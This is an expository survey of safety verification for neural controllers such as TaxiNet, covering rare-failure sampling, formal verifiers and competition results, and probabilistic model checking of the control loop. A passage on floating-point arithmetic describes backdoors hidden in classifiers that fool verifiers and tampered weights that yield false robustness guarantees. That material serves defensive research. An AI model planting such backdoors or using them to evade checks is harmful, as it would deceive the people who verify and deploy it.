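Pomalapally and colleagues tested a neural driving controller on 28 combinations of seven long scenarios and four requirements. Their method simulates the short parts of a scenario separately, and in 15 minutes it produced an average of 14.6 times as many runs as simulating each long scenario whole. Its estimates differed by an average of 0.029 from those it gave with 1,000 runs per part. For whole-scenario simulation, the average difference from its own 1,000-run results was 0.039. However, the parts ran in parallel, and when both methods had the same total computing time, the differences were 0.038 and 0.039. The saving in computing time comes from reusing the same short runs for many long scenarios.

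Those figures measure how quickly each method settles, not whether the two agree. Across the 28 combinations, the two methods' 1,000-run results differed by 0.039 on average, more than the sampling error of a plain 1,000-run estimate, which is at most 0.016. The largest gap was 0.116, for a route that visits the curve, intersection and roundabout in random order. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute this gap to cars entering a part of the route in states that the separate runs rarely covered.

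The method combines estimates but doesn't produce a confidence bound for the whole route. It suits quick comparisons during development, when the probabilities are values such as 0.3 or 0.7. It is too imprecise for a failure probability of one in a million, because an error of 0.039 is 39,000 times as large.

### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer who receives a small failure probability should ask for the weights as well as the result. The effective sample size shows how many equally weighted failures would carry the same information:

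$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

The sums cover the failing runs. In the 540-run example, about 270 runs fail, and their effective sample size is about 85. A value of 3 would mean that a few runs determine the estimate. A high value doesn't rule out a missed region, because only sampled runs have weights. The sampler that reported half the true rate would also score about 85.

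The average weight of all runs, including the passes, is more informative and should be close to 1. In the example it is usually below 0.2 for a batch of 540 runs, because the sampler hardly visits the ordinary disturbances around zero, let alone the negative ones. Using the estimate then means assuming that the system doesn't fail in the regions the sampler skipped, and the team needs other evidence for that.

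Starting the sampler from several places can expose a missed region, but only if the reviewer compares where the failures occur as well as their rates. Samplers started at 4.75 and −4.75 would both give an estimate of 1.02 in a million, even though they had found different failures. Failures from an earlier falsification search make good starting points.

The reviewer can also loosen the failure threshold and compare the sampler's estimate with plain sampling. If the limits in the two-sided example move from 4.75 to 3, 10,000 plain runs will contain about 27 failures, while a sampler centred on 3 predicts only 13 or 14. For TaxiNet, the looser threshold might be straying 1.5 metres from the centre-line instead of leaving the runway. This check can miss a kind of failure that has no milder form.

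### When the assumed conditions are wrong

All of these methods take the ordinary distribution of conditions as given. If the standard deviation of the disturbance is 1.1 instead of 1, the probability of exceeding 4.75 rises from 1.02 to 7.9 in a million. A 10% error in one input therefore makes the estimate nearly eight times too low, and more runs won't reveal the error. Estimates of rare failures are especially sensitive to such errors because they depend on extreme conditions, for which a team has the least data.

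Recorded traffic has this problem because it contains few crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) points out that simulated drivers can behave realistically and still crash at the wrong rate. It therefore adjusts the probabilities of different human errors until each type of crash occurs about as often in simulation as in real statistics. The method assumes that the number of crashes an error causes is proportional to the error's probability. This holds only for small changes, so the method adjusts the probabilities in repeated steps.

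A team can use its saved runs to test how much the estimate depends on these assumptions, without running the simulator again. It replaces the ordinary density $f$ in each weight with a plausible alternative and recalculates the estimate. If plausible alternatives give estimates from 1 to 8 failures in a million, the team should report that range, even if the statistical interval around each estimate is narrow.

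## Proving properties of a neural network by itself

A formal proof about a network needs no assumption about how often each condition occurs, because it covers every input in a stated region. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the question put to a verifier, the program that looks for the proof, as

$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x))$$

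In words: for every input $x$ that satisfies condition $P$, does the network's output $f(x)$ satisfy condition $Q$?

Most research concerns local robustness. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes this property for an image classifier, where $P$ covers all images that differ slightly from a given one and $Q$ requires the same label for all of them. TaxiNet outputs numbers rather than labels, so its version might let each of the 216,000 colour values in a picture change by up to one brightness step out of 255 and require the position estimate to move by less than half a metre. The number of such pictures has about 103,000 digits, so nobody can test them one by one.

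### A network with two neurons

Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Two of them are enough to compute the absolute value of a number:

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

For $x = -0.4$, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.4, so the output is 0.4. Suppose the requirement is that the output never exceeds 1.5 when $x$ is between −1 and 1. The network meets this requirement because its output never exceeds 1 over that range.

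Interval bound propagation passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but loose, because it adds the first neuron's maximum, which occurs at $x = 1$, to the second's, which occurs at $x = -1$, and no input produces both. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the bound neither proves the property nor provides a counterexample.

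Splitting the range at zero is enough to prove the requirement. From 0 to 1, the second neuron always gives 0, so the sum is at most 1. From −1 to 0, the first neuron always gives 0, so the sum is again at most 1.

A better bound would have made the split unnecessary. On this range, $\max(0,x)$ never rises above the straight line $(x+1)/2$, and $\max(0,-x)$ never rises above $(1-x)/2$. Adding the two lines cancels $x$ and leaves a maximum of exactly 1. The leading verifiers pass lines like these from layer to layer, which is called linear bound propagation. In larger networks the gaps between the lines and the true outputs build up, so the verifiers still have to split. They combine bounding and splitting in a procedure called branch and bound:

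1. Calculate bounds for the whole region. If they satisfy the requirement, the verifier has proved it.
2. Otherwise, search the region for an input that breaks the requirement.
3. If the search finds none, split the input region, or split one neuron into its zero and positive cases, and treat each part in the same way.
4. Stop when the bounds have proved every part, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

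If the verifier times out, it has neither proved nor disproved the property. If it returns a counterexample, an engineer can easily confirm it by running that input through the network. For example, if the limit were 0.9, the verifier might return $x = 0.95$. A proof is harder to confirm, so the engineer usually has to trust the verifier.

Splitting takes a lot of computation because every neuron that could be either zero or positive can double the number of cases. With 300 such neurons there are up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Tight bounds avoid many of these splits by showing that a neuron can only be zero or only be positive.

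### Exact solvers and ACAS Xu

Integer programming instead describes the network with equations and inequalities, and asks whether any input can break the requirement. It gives each neuron a variable $d$ that must be 0 or 1. For $y = \max(0,x)$ on the range above, the constraints are

$$y \ge 0,\quad y \ge x,\quad y \le d,\quad y \le x + 1 - d$$

When $d$ is 1, the constraints force $y$ to equal $x$, and when $d$ is 0, they force $y$ to be 0. If the engineer describes the second neuron in the same way and adds the constraint that the output is above 1.5, the constraints have no solution, which proves the requirement.

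Exact solvers are complete, meaning they can prove every true requirement given enough time. Interval bounds without splitting are sound but incomplete. They never prove a false requirement, but they can fail to prove a true one. Exact verification is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

The early work centred on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft from the same family as ACAS X. It has 45 small networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance and angle to another aircraft, and recommends a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict". Cordeiro and colleagues describe one of the engineers' requirements, which is that the network must not report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

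*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a constraint solver that could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver lets a neuron's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, then repairs the inconsistency, often without splitting the neuron into separate cases. Some ACAS Xu problems still took days or never finished.

Proofs about a neural network by itself are now routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three verifiers solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* is a worked example that comes with MATLAB.

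The 186 checks produced 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, so a network broke a requirement in about a quarter of them. Each counterexample is a single bad recommendation, which a later recommendation may correct.

### What current verifiers can solve

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that runs verifiers on shared problems. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which uses linear bounds and branch and bound on a graphics processor, won in 2025 and 2026. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 92%, and PyRAT came third with 79%. Vibecheck's two developers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write it over two months.

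These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2026 problem sets:

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
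| Photo classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Photo classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change, while the transformer problems allow every pixel to change slightly, and transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The overall 94% also doesn't predict the result for a team's own network, because people chose these problems for a competition and almost a third involve the tiny sentence classifiers.

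Verifiers also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, the judges recorded one wrong answer from α,β-CROWN, none from Vibecheck or PyRAT, and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. These counts combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's error was in a problem set where the designers had planted counterexamples that ordinary searches miss.

False proofs can go unnoticed when nobody knows the right answer. In one competition, the verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while no other verifier reported more than 123. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, and the transformer set's designers had removed images with known counterexamples, so the judges had little chance of catching a false proof there. A team can reduce this risk by running two verifiers that don't share code. The organisers want verifiers to eventually output each proof in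 a form that a separate program can check.

Rounding makes it even harder to judge verifiers' answers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports counterexamples that broke a requirement on one computer but not on another. When the judges also accepted counterexamples that fell short of breaking the requirement by up to a millionth, the number of wrong answers rose from 62 to 495, mostly from one tool that relies on sampling. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample can overturn another verifier's proof only if it breaks the requirement with no tolerance when the judges rerun it.

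### When a few bad inputs are acceptable

A team may accept a network that violates a requirement on some inputs if those inputs are rare enough. Some methods prove that they are, while others give only statistical confidence.

| Method | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Branch and bound with probabilities | The share of safe inputs lies between two numbers | Proof, for the assumed input distribution |
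| Sampling | The share of safe inputs is at least a stated number | Statistical confidence, for the assumed input distribution |
| Randomised smoothing | No change below a stated size alters the majority vote on this picture | Statistical confidence |

Suppose the two-neuron network's output must stay at or below 0.9, and $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. If a verifier splits the range into four equal parts, its bounds prove the middle two safe, so at least 50% of inputs are safe. Splitting the outer parts in half raises the proven share to 75%, and further splits bring it closer to the true share, 90%.

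Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024), in *SAVER*, present a sampling tool that treats the network as a black box. To measure a share to within ε, with at most a chance β of a larger error, it needs

$$N \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\beta}$$

independent samples. An error of 0.1 and a failure chance of 0.001 give 380.05, so the tool needs 381. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues used these numbers on a simulated aircraft steered by a version of TaxiNet, so their samples were runs of the whole control loop. The aircraft started 5 metres from the centre-line, pointing 10 degrees off, with random noise in every pixel. It had 100 metres to get within 1 metre of the line, and had to succeed at least 90% of the time.

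The 381 runs took two hours, and the system did not meet the requirement. The tool then calculated that a limit of 1.9 metres would cover 90% of the runs. The formula holds for every possible limit, so the limit can be chosen after the runs. But the measured share can be wrong by up to 10 percentage points, so the runs guarantee only that the aircraft gets within 1.9 metres at least 80% of the time.

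The tool's other method takes the worst of 126 runs as the limit, which gave 2.25 metres. This actually guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that at least 90% of runs stay within the limit. The failure-free formula from earlier shows that 66 runs would have been enough for that guarantee. Neither method suits rare failures, because reducing the error in the measured share to 0.001 takes 3.8 million samples.

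Randomised smoothing uses sampling to make a claim about every small change to a picture. The system adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a probability of at least $p$ on a noisy copy, no change with a total size below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the vote. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If 688 noisy copies all get the same label, $p$ is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, $R$ is 0.58.

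The formula for $R$ is a theorem, but $p$ is estimated by sampling, so the result holds only with statistical confidence. It also applies to the majority vote, not the original network, so the system has to classify hundreds of noisy copies of each picture in operation. A change of 0.58 is also small, since spreading it evenly over a picture of TaxiNet's size moves each colour value by about a third of one brightness step.

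### Small pixel changes are not fog

Research concentrates on robustness because, according to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), it is well defined even for tasks that lack a usable specification. Cordeiro and colleagues note that nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the realistic inputs, so researchers draw a small region around each known picture and leave the space between the regions unchecked. A robustness proof doesn't show that the network is right about the known picture. If TaxiNet places the aircraft 3 metres too far left in that picture, a proof can show that it will make nearly the same mistake on every picture in the region around it.

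Making the regions larger doesn't help much. Suppose fog brightens some pixels by 60 steps out of 255. A region that allows every pixel to change by 60 steps includes the foggy picture, but it can also include pictures with the centre-line erased or drawn somewhere else. No network can give the right position for all of them, so the verifier will find a counterexample unrelated to fog. The same problem arises with a new road marking, because it changes a few pixels a lot.

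One reply is to define the region by its meaning. An engineer can put an extra layer in front of the network that blends a clear picture $x_0$ with plain white $w$:

$$x(t) = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,w$$

The only input is now the fog strength $t$, and a verifier can check every value in a range such as 0 to 0.3. Real fog obscures distant objects more, so a useful layer would also need the distance to each point in the picture.

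A generator, a network that produces images, can represent more kinds of variation. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of competition problems for a taxiing aircraft. The generator produces the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier treats the generator and the steering network as one network with four inputs. The leading verifiers solved all 60 problems, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. Each proof shows that the steering output stays close to a simple formula over a range of positions and headings. Engineers can use this result in a calculation for the control loop. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) similarly computes bounds on a vehicle's control actions over regions of a generator's inputs.

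These proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce, and a generator can miss the same cases as a learned simulator. Regions with a physical meaning can also be tiny. In a 2026 problem set about camera movement, α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 problems, but the movements were around a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

Another response is verified training, which includes the verifier's bounds in the training objective so that the network is easier to prove robust. This lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos with ten labels, Ladner and colleagues report a network that labels 84% of photos correctly, with proofs of robustness to changes of 2 brightness steps for 66%. For changes of 8 steps, a similar network labels 57% correctly and has proofs for 35%. Ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A pedestrian detector that lost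 that much accuracy would probably be more dangerous, even with the proofs.

Verification is more useful where the requirement is clear, as it was for Collins Aerospace's altitude network. The company also supplied the competition with networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings. One requirement for these networks is that the estimate stay within a stated range when the readings are within stated ranges.

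### Proofs about real numbers, computers that round

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers. Computers round, and the result can depend on the precision and on the order of the additions. For example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ is 1 in exact arithmetic and in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, but 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, because $2^{24} + 1$ is rounded to $2^{24}$.

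Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used sums like this to hide backdoors in a digit classifier. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit. Every verifier they tested missed a backdoor triggered by a precision other than the one the verifier used. Changing the order of the additions can also trigger a backdoor. Another version got almost every digit wrong when a graphics processor handled images one at a time, but got 98.11% right when it handled ten together. The verifiers did detect that backdoor.

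These networks were deliberately sabotaged, and ordinary rounding is much less harmful. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied a quicker check that uses an upper limit on how fast a network's outputs can change. If the winning label leads by 2 points, and a picture change of size 1 can reduce the lead by at most 5, then no change smaller than 0.4 can alter the label. Murray searched three normally trained networks for test images that passed this check but had a nearby image with a different label. The search found none at the usual sizes of change and succeeded only for changes of about two millionths or less.

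After Murray tampered with the weights, the search found false guarantees at the usual sizes for 0.25% of the certified images in one network and 7.9% in another. The first network still classified 98.33% of its test images correctly, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the tampering. A team that trained its own network and controls the file therefore faces less risk from rounding than a team that downloaded one.

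Murray's own check adds an allowance for rounding. It rejects all the false guarantees he found and takes only milliseconds per picture. Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the precision and the order of operations on the deployed computer, and having the verifier follow exactly the same steps. This approach is more realistic for a dedicated flight computer than for a shared graphics processor.

Proving properties of the program code would also cover rounding, but general software verifiers often fail on neural networks. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the verifier ESBMC solved 162 of 912 problems and ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC solved 371 but gave wrong answers on 121.

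### Language models

The competition's sentence classifiers, one of which recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, show how far this approach can be applied to language. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier works on 30 numbers per sentence. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways, treated each set of 30 numbers as a point, and drew the smallest box containing the resulting points. The verifier then checked whether the classifier gave the right label everywhere in the box.

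α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 problems and found counterexamples in 61% of them. But a counterexample is a point in the box, and there may be no sentence that produces it. A proof has the opposite weakness, because a user can phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box. Cordeiro and colleagues call this separation between the numbers a network processes and the things they represent the embedding gap.

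For a model that writes whole answers, the output condition is missing too. Nobody has written a formula that separates answers containing dangerous medical advice from those that don't, and faster verifiers won't solve this. Murray notes that researchers have already applied checks like those he studied to models with billions of parameters, but those checks establish robustness, and a robust model can still give harmful answers consistently.

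The paper on the sentence problems suggests using small verified classifiers as filters in front of larger models. The proof then covers the filter's decisions inside the chosen boxes, and the team has to sample real users' questions to estimate how often they fall outside them.

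## Calculating the failure probability of the whole control loop

A proof about TaxiNet alone doesn't show where the aircraft will end up, because every steering command changes the next picture. Probabilistic model checking covers the whole loop, but the camera and the network are far too complicated to include in its mathematical model, so engineers replace both with a perception abstraction. This is a small model, often just a table of how often the network makes each error.

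### Why an accurate network can still be unsafe

An accuracy score counts a harmless error and a dangerous one equally. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre-line but pointing right, so it should steer left. If TaxiNet wrongly reports that the aircraft is also to the right of the line, the controller still steers left, and the error does no harm. If TaxiNet instead reports that the aircraft is pointing left, the controller steers further right, and the aircraft passes its 35-degree limit.

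A more accurate network can be more dangerous. When the aircraft points right, TaxiNet classifies the heading correctly 51.6% of the time, as straight 37.7% of the time and as left 10.7% of the time. A hypothetical network that classifies the same heading correctly 70% of the time and as left the other 30% would be more accurate, but on the centre-line it would turn the aircraft too far in 26% of cases, compared with 9.5% for TaxiNet.

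### Building the model

To calculate such figures, Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the taxiway into five bands. The central band extends 1.6 metres to either side of the line, the next two reach 4.8 metres, and the outer two reach the 8-metre limit. They divided heading into three bands: straight (within about 11.7 degrees), left and right. Each combination of a position band and a heading band is one cell.

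They then ran TaxiNet on Boeing's 11,108 labelled images and counted its answers. These are the counts for heading:

| True heading | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 (95.7%) | 91 (4.3%) | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 (30.4%) | 4,748 (67.5%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Right | 211 (10.7%) | 744 (37.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

Each percentage is a count divided by the total for its row. If $C(s, \hat{s})$ is the number of images with true value $s$ that the network reported as $\hat{s}$, the estimated probability of that report is

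$$\alpha(s, \hat{s}) = \frac{C(s, \hat{s})}{\sum_{s'} C(s, s')}$$

The same calculation for position shows that when an aircraft is in the central band, TaxiNet estimates its position as central with probability 0.842, right of the line with probability 0.148 and left of it with probability 0.010. The size of the table depends only on the number of bands, so the method works equally well for a network with a billion weights.

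The controller needs only nine rules:

| Reported position | Reported heading left | Reported heading straight | Reported heading right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the line | Steer right | Steer right | Go straight |
| Central | Steer right | Go straight | Steer left |
| Right of the line | Go straight | Steer left | Steer left |

Steering right from a straight heading moves the aircraft one band to the right and leaves it pointing right. If it is already pointing right, going straight moves it another band to the right, steering left straightens it, and steering right again exceeds the heading limit. The rules for the left side mirror these.

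The error table, controller and motion rules together form a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next cell depends only on the current cell.

### One step by hand

Take the aircraft on the centre-line, pointing right. It breaks the heading limit if the controller steers right, which can happen in two ways:

- TaxiNet reports a central position and a left heading, with probability 0.842 × 0.107 = 0.090.
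- TaxiNet reports a position left of the line and a heading that is straight or left, with probability 0.010 × (0.377 + 0.107) = 0.005.

The total is about 0.095. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that position and heading errors are independent, an assumption Păsăreanu and colleagues accepted to keep the model simple.

An aircraft that starts on the line, pointing straight, takes at least three moves to leave the taxiway. To leave on the right, it first wrongly steers right with probability 0.266, which puts it one band to the right and pointing right. It then wrongly goes straight twice, with probabilities 0.199 and 0.172, which takes it off the edge. The product of the three probabilities is 0.0091. The equivalent route on the left has a probability of 0.00006.

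Longer runs have far too many routes to add up by hand, so Păsăreanu and colleagues used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. The cross-track error is set to −1 in the model when the aircraft leaves the taxiway, so the question to PRISM is

$$P_{=?}\,[\,\mathrm{F}\;(\mathrm{cte} = -1)\,]$$

which means "what is the probability that the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway?" F has the same meaning as the diamond in the earlier formulas. PRISM answered in less than a tenth of a second for the longest runs.

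### The results, with and without a guard

Păsăreanu and colleagues also modelled a guard, a check that rejects images on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong. They built it from 5,554 other images by recording the values of neurons in TaxiNet's last layers and training a decision tree to find patterns associated with errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One pattern matched 755 images, and TaxiNet was wrong on all of them. The guard rejected 17.9% of the 11,108 test images. When it rejects an image, the system takes another, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts and hands over to a fail-safe mechanism.

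On the accepted pictures, the step worked out above becomes 0.909 × 0.048 + 0.010 × 0.368, or about 0.047, which is half the earlier figure. The paper presents the PRISM results as graphs. Recalculating them from its published code gives:

| Length of run | Left the taxiway | Same, with guard | Turned too far | Same, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 moves | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 29 moves | 21% | 14% | 25% | 13% |

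A run ends at its first failure, so adding the columns gives the total failure rate. The guard reduces this rate from 46% to 27% in the longer runs. It raised heading accuracy only from 70% to 76% and position accuracy from 62% to 66%, so modest changes in accuracy can greatly change how often the loop fails.

These percentages are poor predictions for a real aircraft. An aircraft 1.5 metres from the line counts as central and one 1.7 metres away counts as a full band to the side, and a single turn can move it from one to the other. A move also has no set duration in the model. At a taxi speed of 5 metres per second, drifting sideways by one band takes roughly one to three seconds, so 29 moves might take from half a minute to a minute and a half.

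The model is more useful for deciding what to fix. More than 99% of the three-move departures are to the right. They begin with TaxiNet reporting a straight heading as left, which it does 30.4% of the time. If retraining cut that rate to 2.1%, the rate of the opposite mistake, the chance of leaving the taxiway in three moves would fall from 0.9% to 0.1%. Improving the recognition of left headings, which is already good, would hardly change that chance.

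In the model, the guard almost never causes an abort. Ten rejections in a row have a probability of 0.179 to the tenth power, about 3 in 100 million for each move, and Păsăreanu and colleagues report an abort probability of around one in a million. But this calculation treats ten pictures taken in quick succession as independent. If low sun makes the guard reject one picture, it will probably reject the next nine too. In the extreme case, where the light stays the same for a whole run and alone determines whether the guard accepts a picture, 17.9% of runs would abort. The model also keeps the aircraft still while the system takes new pictures, whereas a real aircraft keeps rolling.

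### Uncertainty in the counts

The percentages in the error table are estimates from a limited number of images, with only 398 in the outermost left band, for example. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to account for this uncertainty. It replaces each probability with an unknown, uses the counts to calculate a range for each unknown, and finds the lowest and highest failure probabilities within those ranges.

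FACT could not analyse runs longer than three moves within two hours, and it managed three only because the team removed every error that never appeared in the data. With those errors kept in, FACT handled one of the two limits for two-move runs and nothing longer. The intervals for the abort probability should also have widened steadily as the confidence level rose, but they did not. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect that the optimisation software handles such small probabilities poorly.

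Leaving unseen errors out of the model is a questionable shortcut. TaxiNet never reported a left heading as right in 2,101 images, so the model assigns this error zero probability, but the data only show at 95% confidence that it happens less than 0.14% of the time. Leaving it out makes little difference here because other failures are so common, and the intervals were almost the same in the one case where the team could compare the model with and without unseen errors. For a network that fails once in a million runs, unseen errors could account for most of the risk.

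### Errors that repeat from picture to picture

FACT accounts for the uncertainty that comes from having few test images, but it assumes that those images are representative of what the aircraft will see and that the mix of conditions doesn't change over time. It also assumes that errors in successive images are independent once the aircraft's cell is known, which is hard to believe because successive images are nearly identical.

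Suppose that TaxiNet makes all its harmful errors in dim light, and that half of all runs take place entirely in dim light. The table of averages stays the same, but each wrong move in the three-move departure becomes twice as likely in the dim runs. The probability of the whole departure is then eight times as high in those runs, or 7.3%. Averaged over all runs, it is 3.6%, four times the figure that the independent model gives.

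In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found this kind of dependence in the Boeing images. They made separate error tables for bright and dark images. TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91% in the bright images and 54% in the dark ones. When the aircraft was on the line and pointing straight, TaxiNet reported a central position and a left heading 621 times in the dark images and was fully correct 499 times. In the bright images, it made that error 44 times and was fully correct 964 times.

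They then calculated the probability of breaking either limit in 40 steps, split into two 20-step periods. The aircraft had at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and pointing straight, and they assumed the worst case for the remaining 10%.

| Light in the two periods | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
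| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Drawn afresh at every step | 30.7% |

The last row shows the old method, which mixes all the images together. Its failure rate of 30.7% over 40 steps is close to the 29% average that would result if half of all runs were bright throughout and half were dark. Dark runs fail so often that further errors add little to the failure rate, because a run can fail only once. However, about 95% of the failures would happen in the dark, which the 30.7% figure doesn't show. A team that knew this could restrict the system to good light.

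For each period, Watson and colleagues calculate a matrix that turns the probabilities of the starting cells into those of the final cells, plus the chance of failing on the way. Analysing a longer run only takes multiplying the matrices. They can also bound the risk when nobody knows the order of the conditions. If the failure probability in one period is at most ε whichever condition applies, and surviving aircraft always end the period in a position where the same bound holds again, the risk over $k$ periods is at most

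$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^k$$

The proof holds with ε = 0.306 for any mixture of bright and dark periods, so the bound on the failure probability reaches 67% after three periods. For bright periods alone, ε can be 0.01, and the bound is 9.6% after ten periods. Both bounds require a suitable starting position.

Splitting the data this way accounts only for the conditions someone thought to separate. Within the dark images, the model still treats successive errors as independent, although a tyre mark or patch of glare could cause the same error several times in a row. Watson and colleagues advise taking the absolute probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are so simplified.

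### Interval models and new conditions

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) deals with two of the earlier problems by replacing the single probabilities in Păsăreanu and colleagues' model with intervals. If a network makes an error in 20 of 200 images, the exact binomial interval for its error rate runs from about 6% to 15%. The model checker then uses the values within the intervals that make the system most likely to fail.

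Their model also handles the edges of cells more carefully. It computes every cell the vehicle might reach from anywhere in its current cell, and the model checker uses the worst case, which gives a lower bound on the probability of success.

They first tested this on a simulated agent that has to reach a target without hitting a wall. They divided a 12-by-12 area into 576 tiles and collected 200 noisy position estimates in each. In one comparison, the method guaranteed a success probability of at least 58%, while the agent succeeded in every test run. Much of that gap comes from the size of the tiles. In a separate test, halving the tile width from 1 unit to 0.5 raised the guaranteed success probability from 3.6% to 99.98% for the same agent. A team that gets a poor result should therefore try smaller tiles before blaming the network.

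In a second case study, a network estimated the position of a small car from a noisy image, and the car had to build up speed to climb a hill. The guarantee was 99.91%, but in both reported starting points the car was already close to the goal and moving towards it at or near top speed.

The more original part of the method checks whether the model still applies somewhere new:

1. Collect fresh pictures in the new conditions and count the errors in each cell.
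2. Use Bayes' rule to turn the counts into a range of plausible error rates, starting from the belief that all rates are equally likely.
3. Draw many sets of rates from that range, and find the share that falls entirely inside the model's intervals.
4. Take the median share over all the cells as the confidence that the model still applies.

For the simulated agent, this confidence was between 65% and 78% in four datasets from the original conditions. It was zero in ten datasets where the position estimates had a constant offset. This was an easy test because the smallest offset was 2.45 units and the agent had to get within 2 units of the target. Peper and colleagues left out smaller offsets because they could not be certain whether the model still applied.

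The median is a risky choice for safety because it can be high while almost half the cells have changed completely, and one bad stretch of runway is enough to make a taxiing system fail. Peper and colleagues chose it because some cells had too little new data for the lowest value to be informative. A reviewer can ask for the results for each cell, and for more pictures from the cells that the aircraft visits most. The original model's confidence level also needs checking, because the formula for the intervals divides the allowed error among the possible estimates in one tile but not among the 576 tiles, so a few tiles may well have intervals that miss the true rate.

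### Guarantees that don't need independent errors

Three other approaches avoid assuming that errors in successive pictures are independent.

| Method | What the team needs | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case reachability | A generator that stands in for the camera | No failure from certain starting cells, for any pictures the generator can produce |
| Assumption generation | A model of the controller and the vehicle | Which sequences of estimates keep the system safe |
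| Conformal prediction | Recorded runs from the conditions of use | A new run stays within a limit with a stated probability |

**Worst-case reachability** calculates every place the vehicle could get to. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applied it to a small taxiing network that reads pictures of 8 by 16 pixels. Like the generator in the competition's taxiing problems, the paper's image generator takes the position, the heading and two extra numbers. In this paper, the extra numbers cover variation such as whether a painted dash is in view. Katz, Corso and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells.

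For each cell, a verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated picture could cause. The motion equations turn these into a box of possible next positions and headings. For example, if the aircraft is 3.00 to 3.17 metres right of the line, pointing 5.0 to 5.5 degrees to the right and moving at 5 metres per second, one second later it is between 3.44 and 3.65 metres right of the line. The method marks every cell that the box touches and repeats the calculation from those cells.

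When the aircraft started anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the set of reachable cells shrank within 16 seconds to a small region near the centre-line and stayed there. The proof allows for the worst image at every step, so it holds even if errors repeat. Cases where the aircraft started near the edge and pointed outwards could not be proved, probably because it has no time to turn back.

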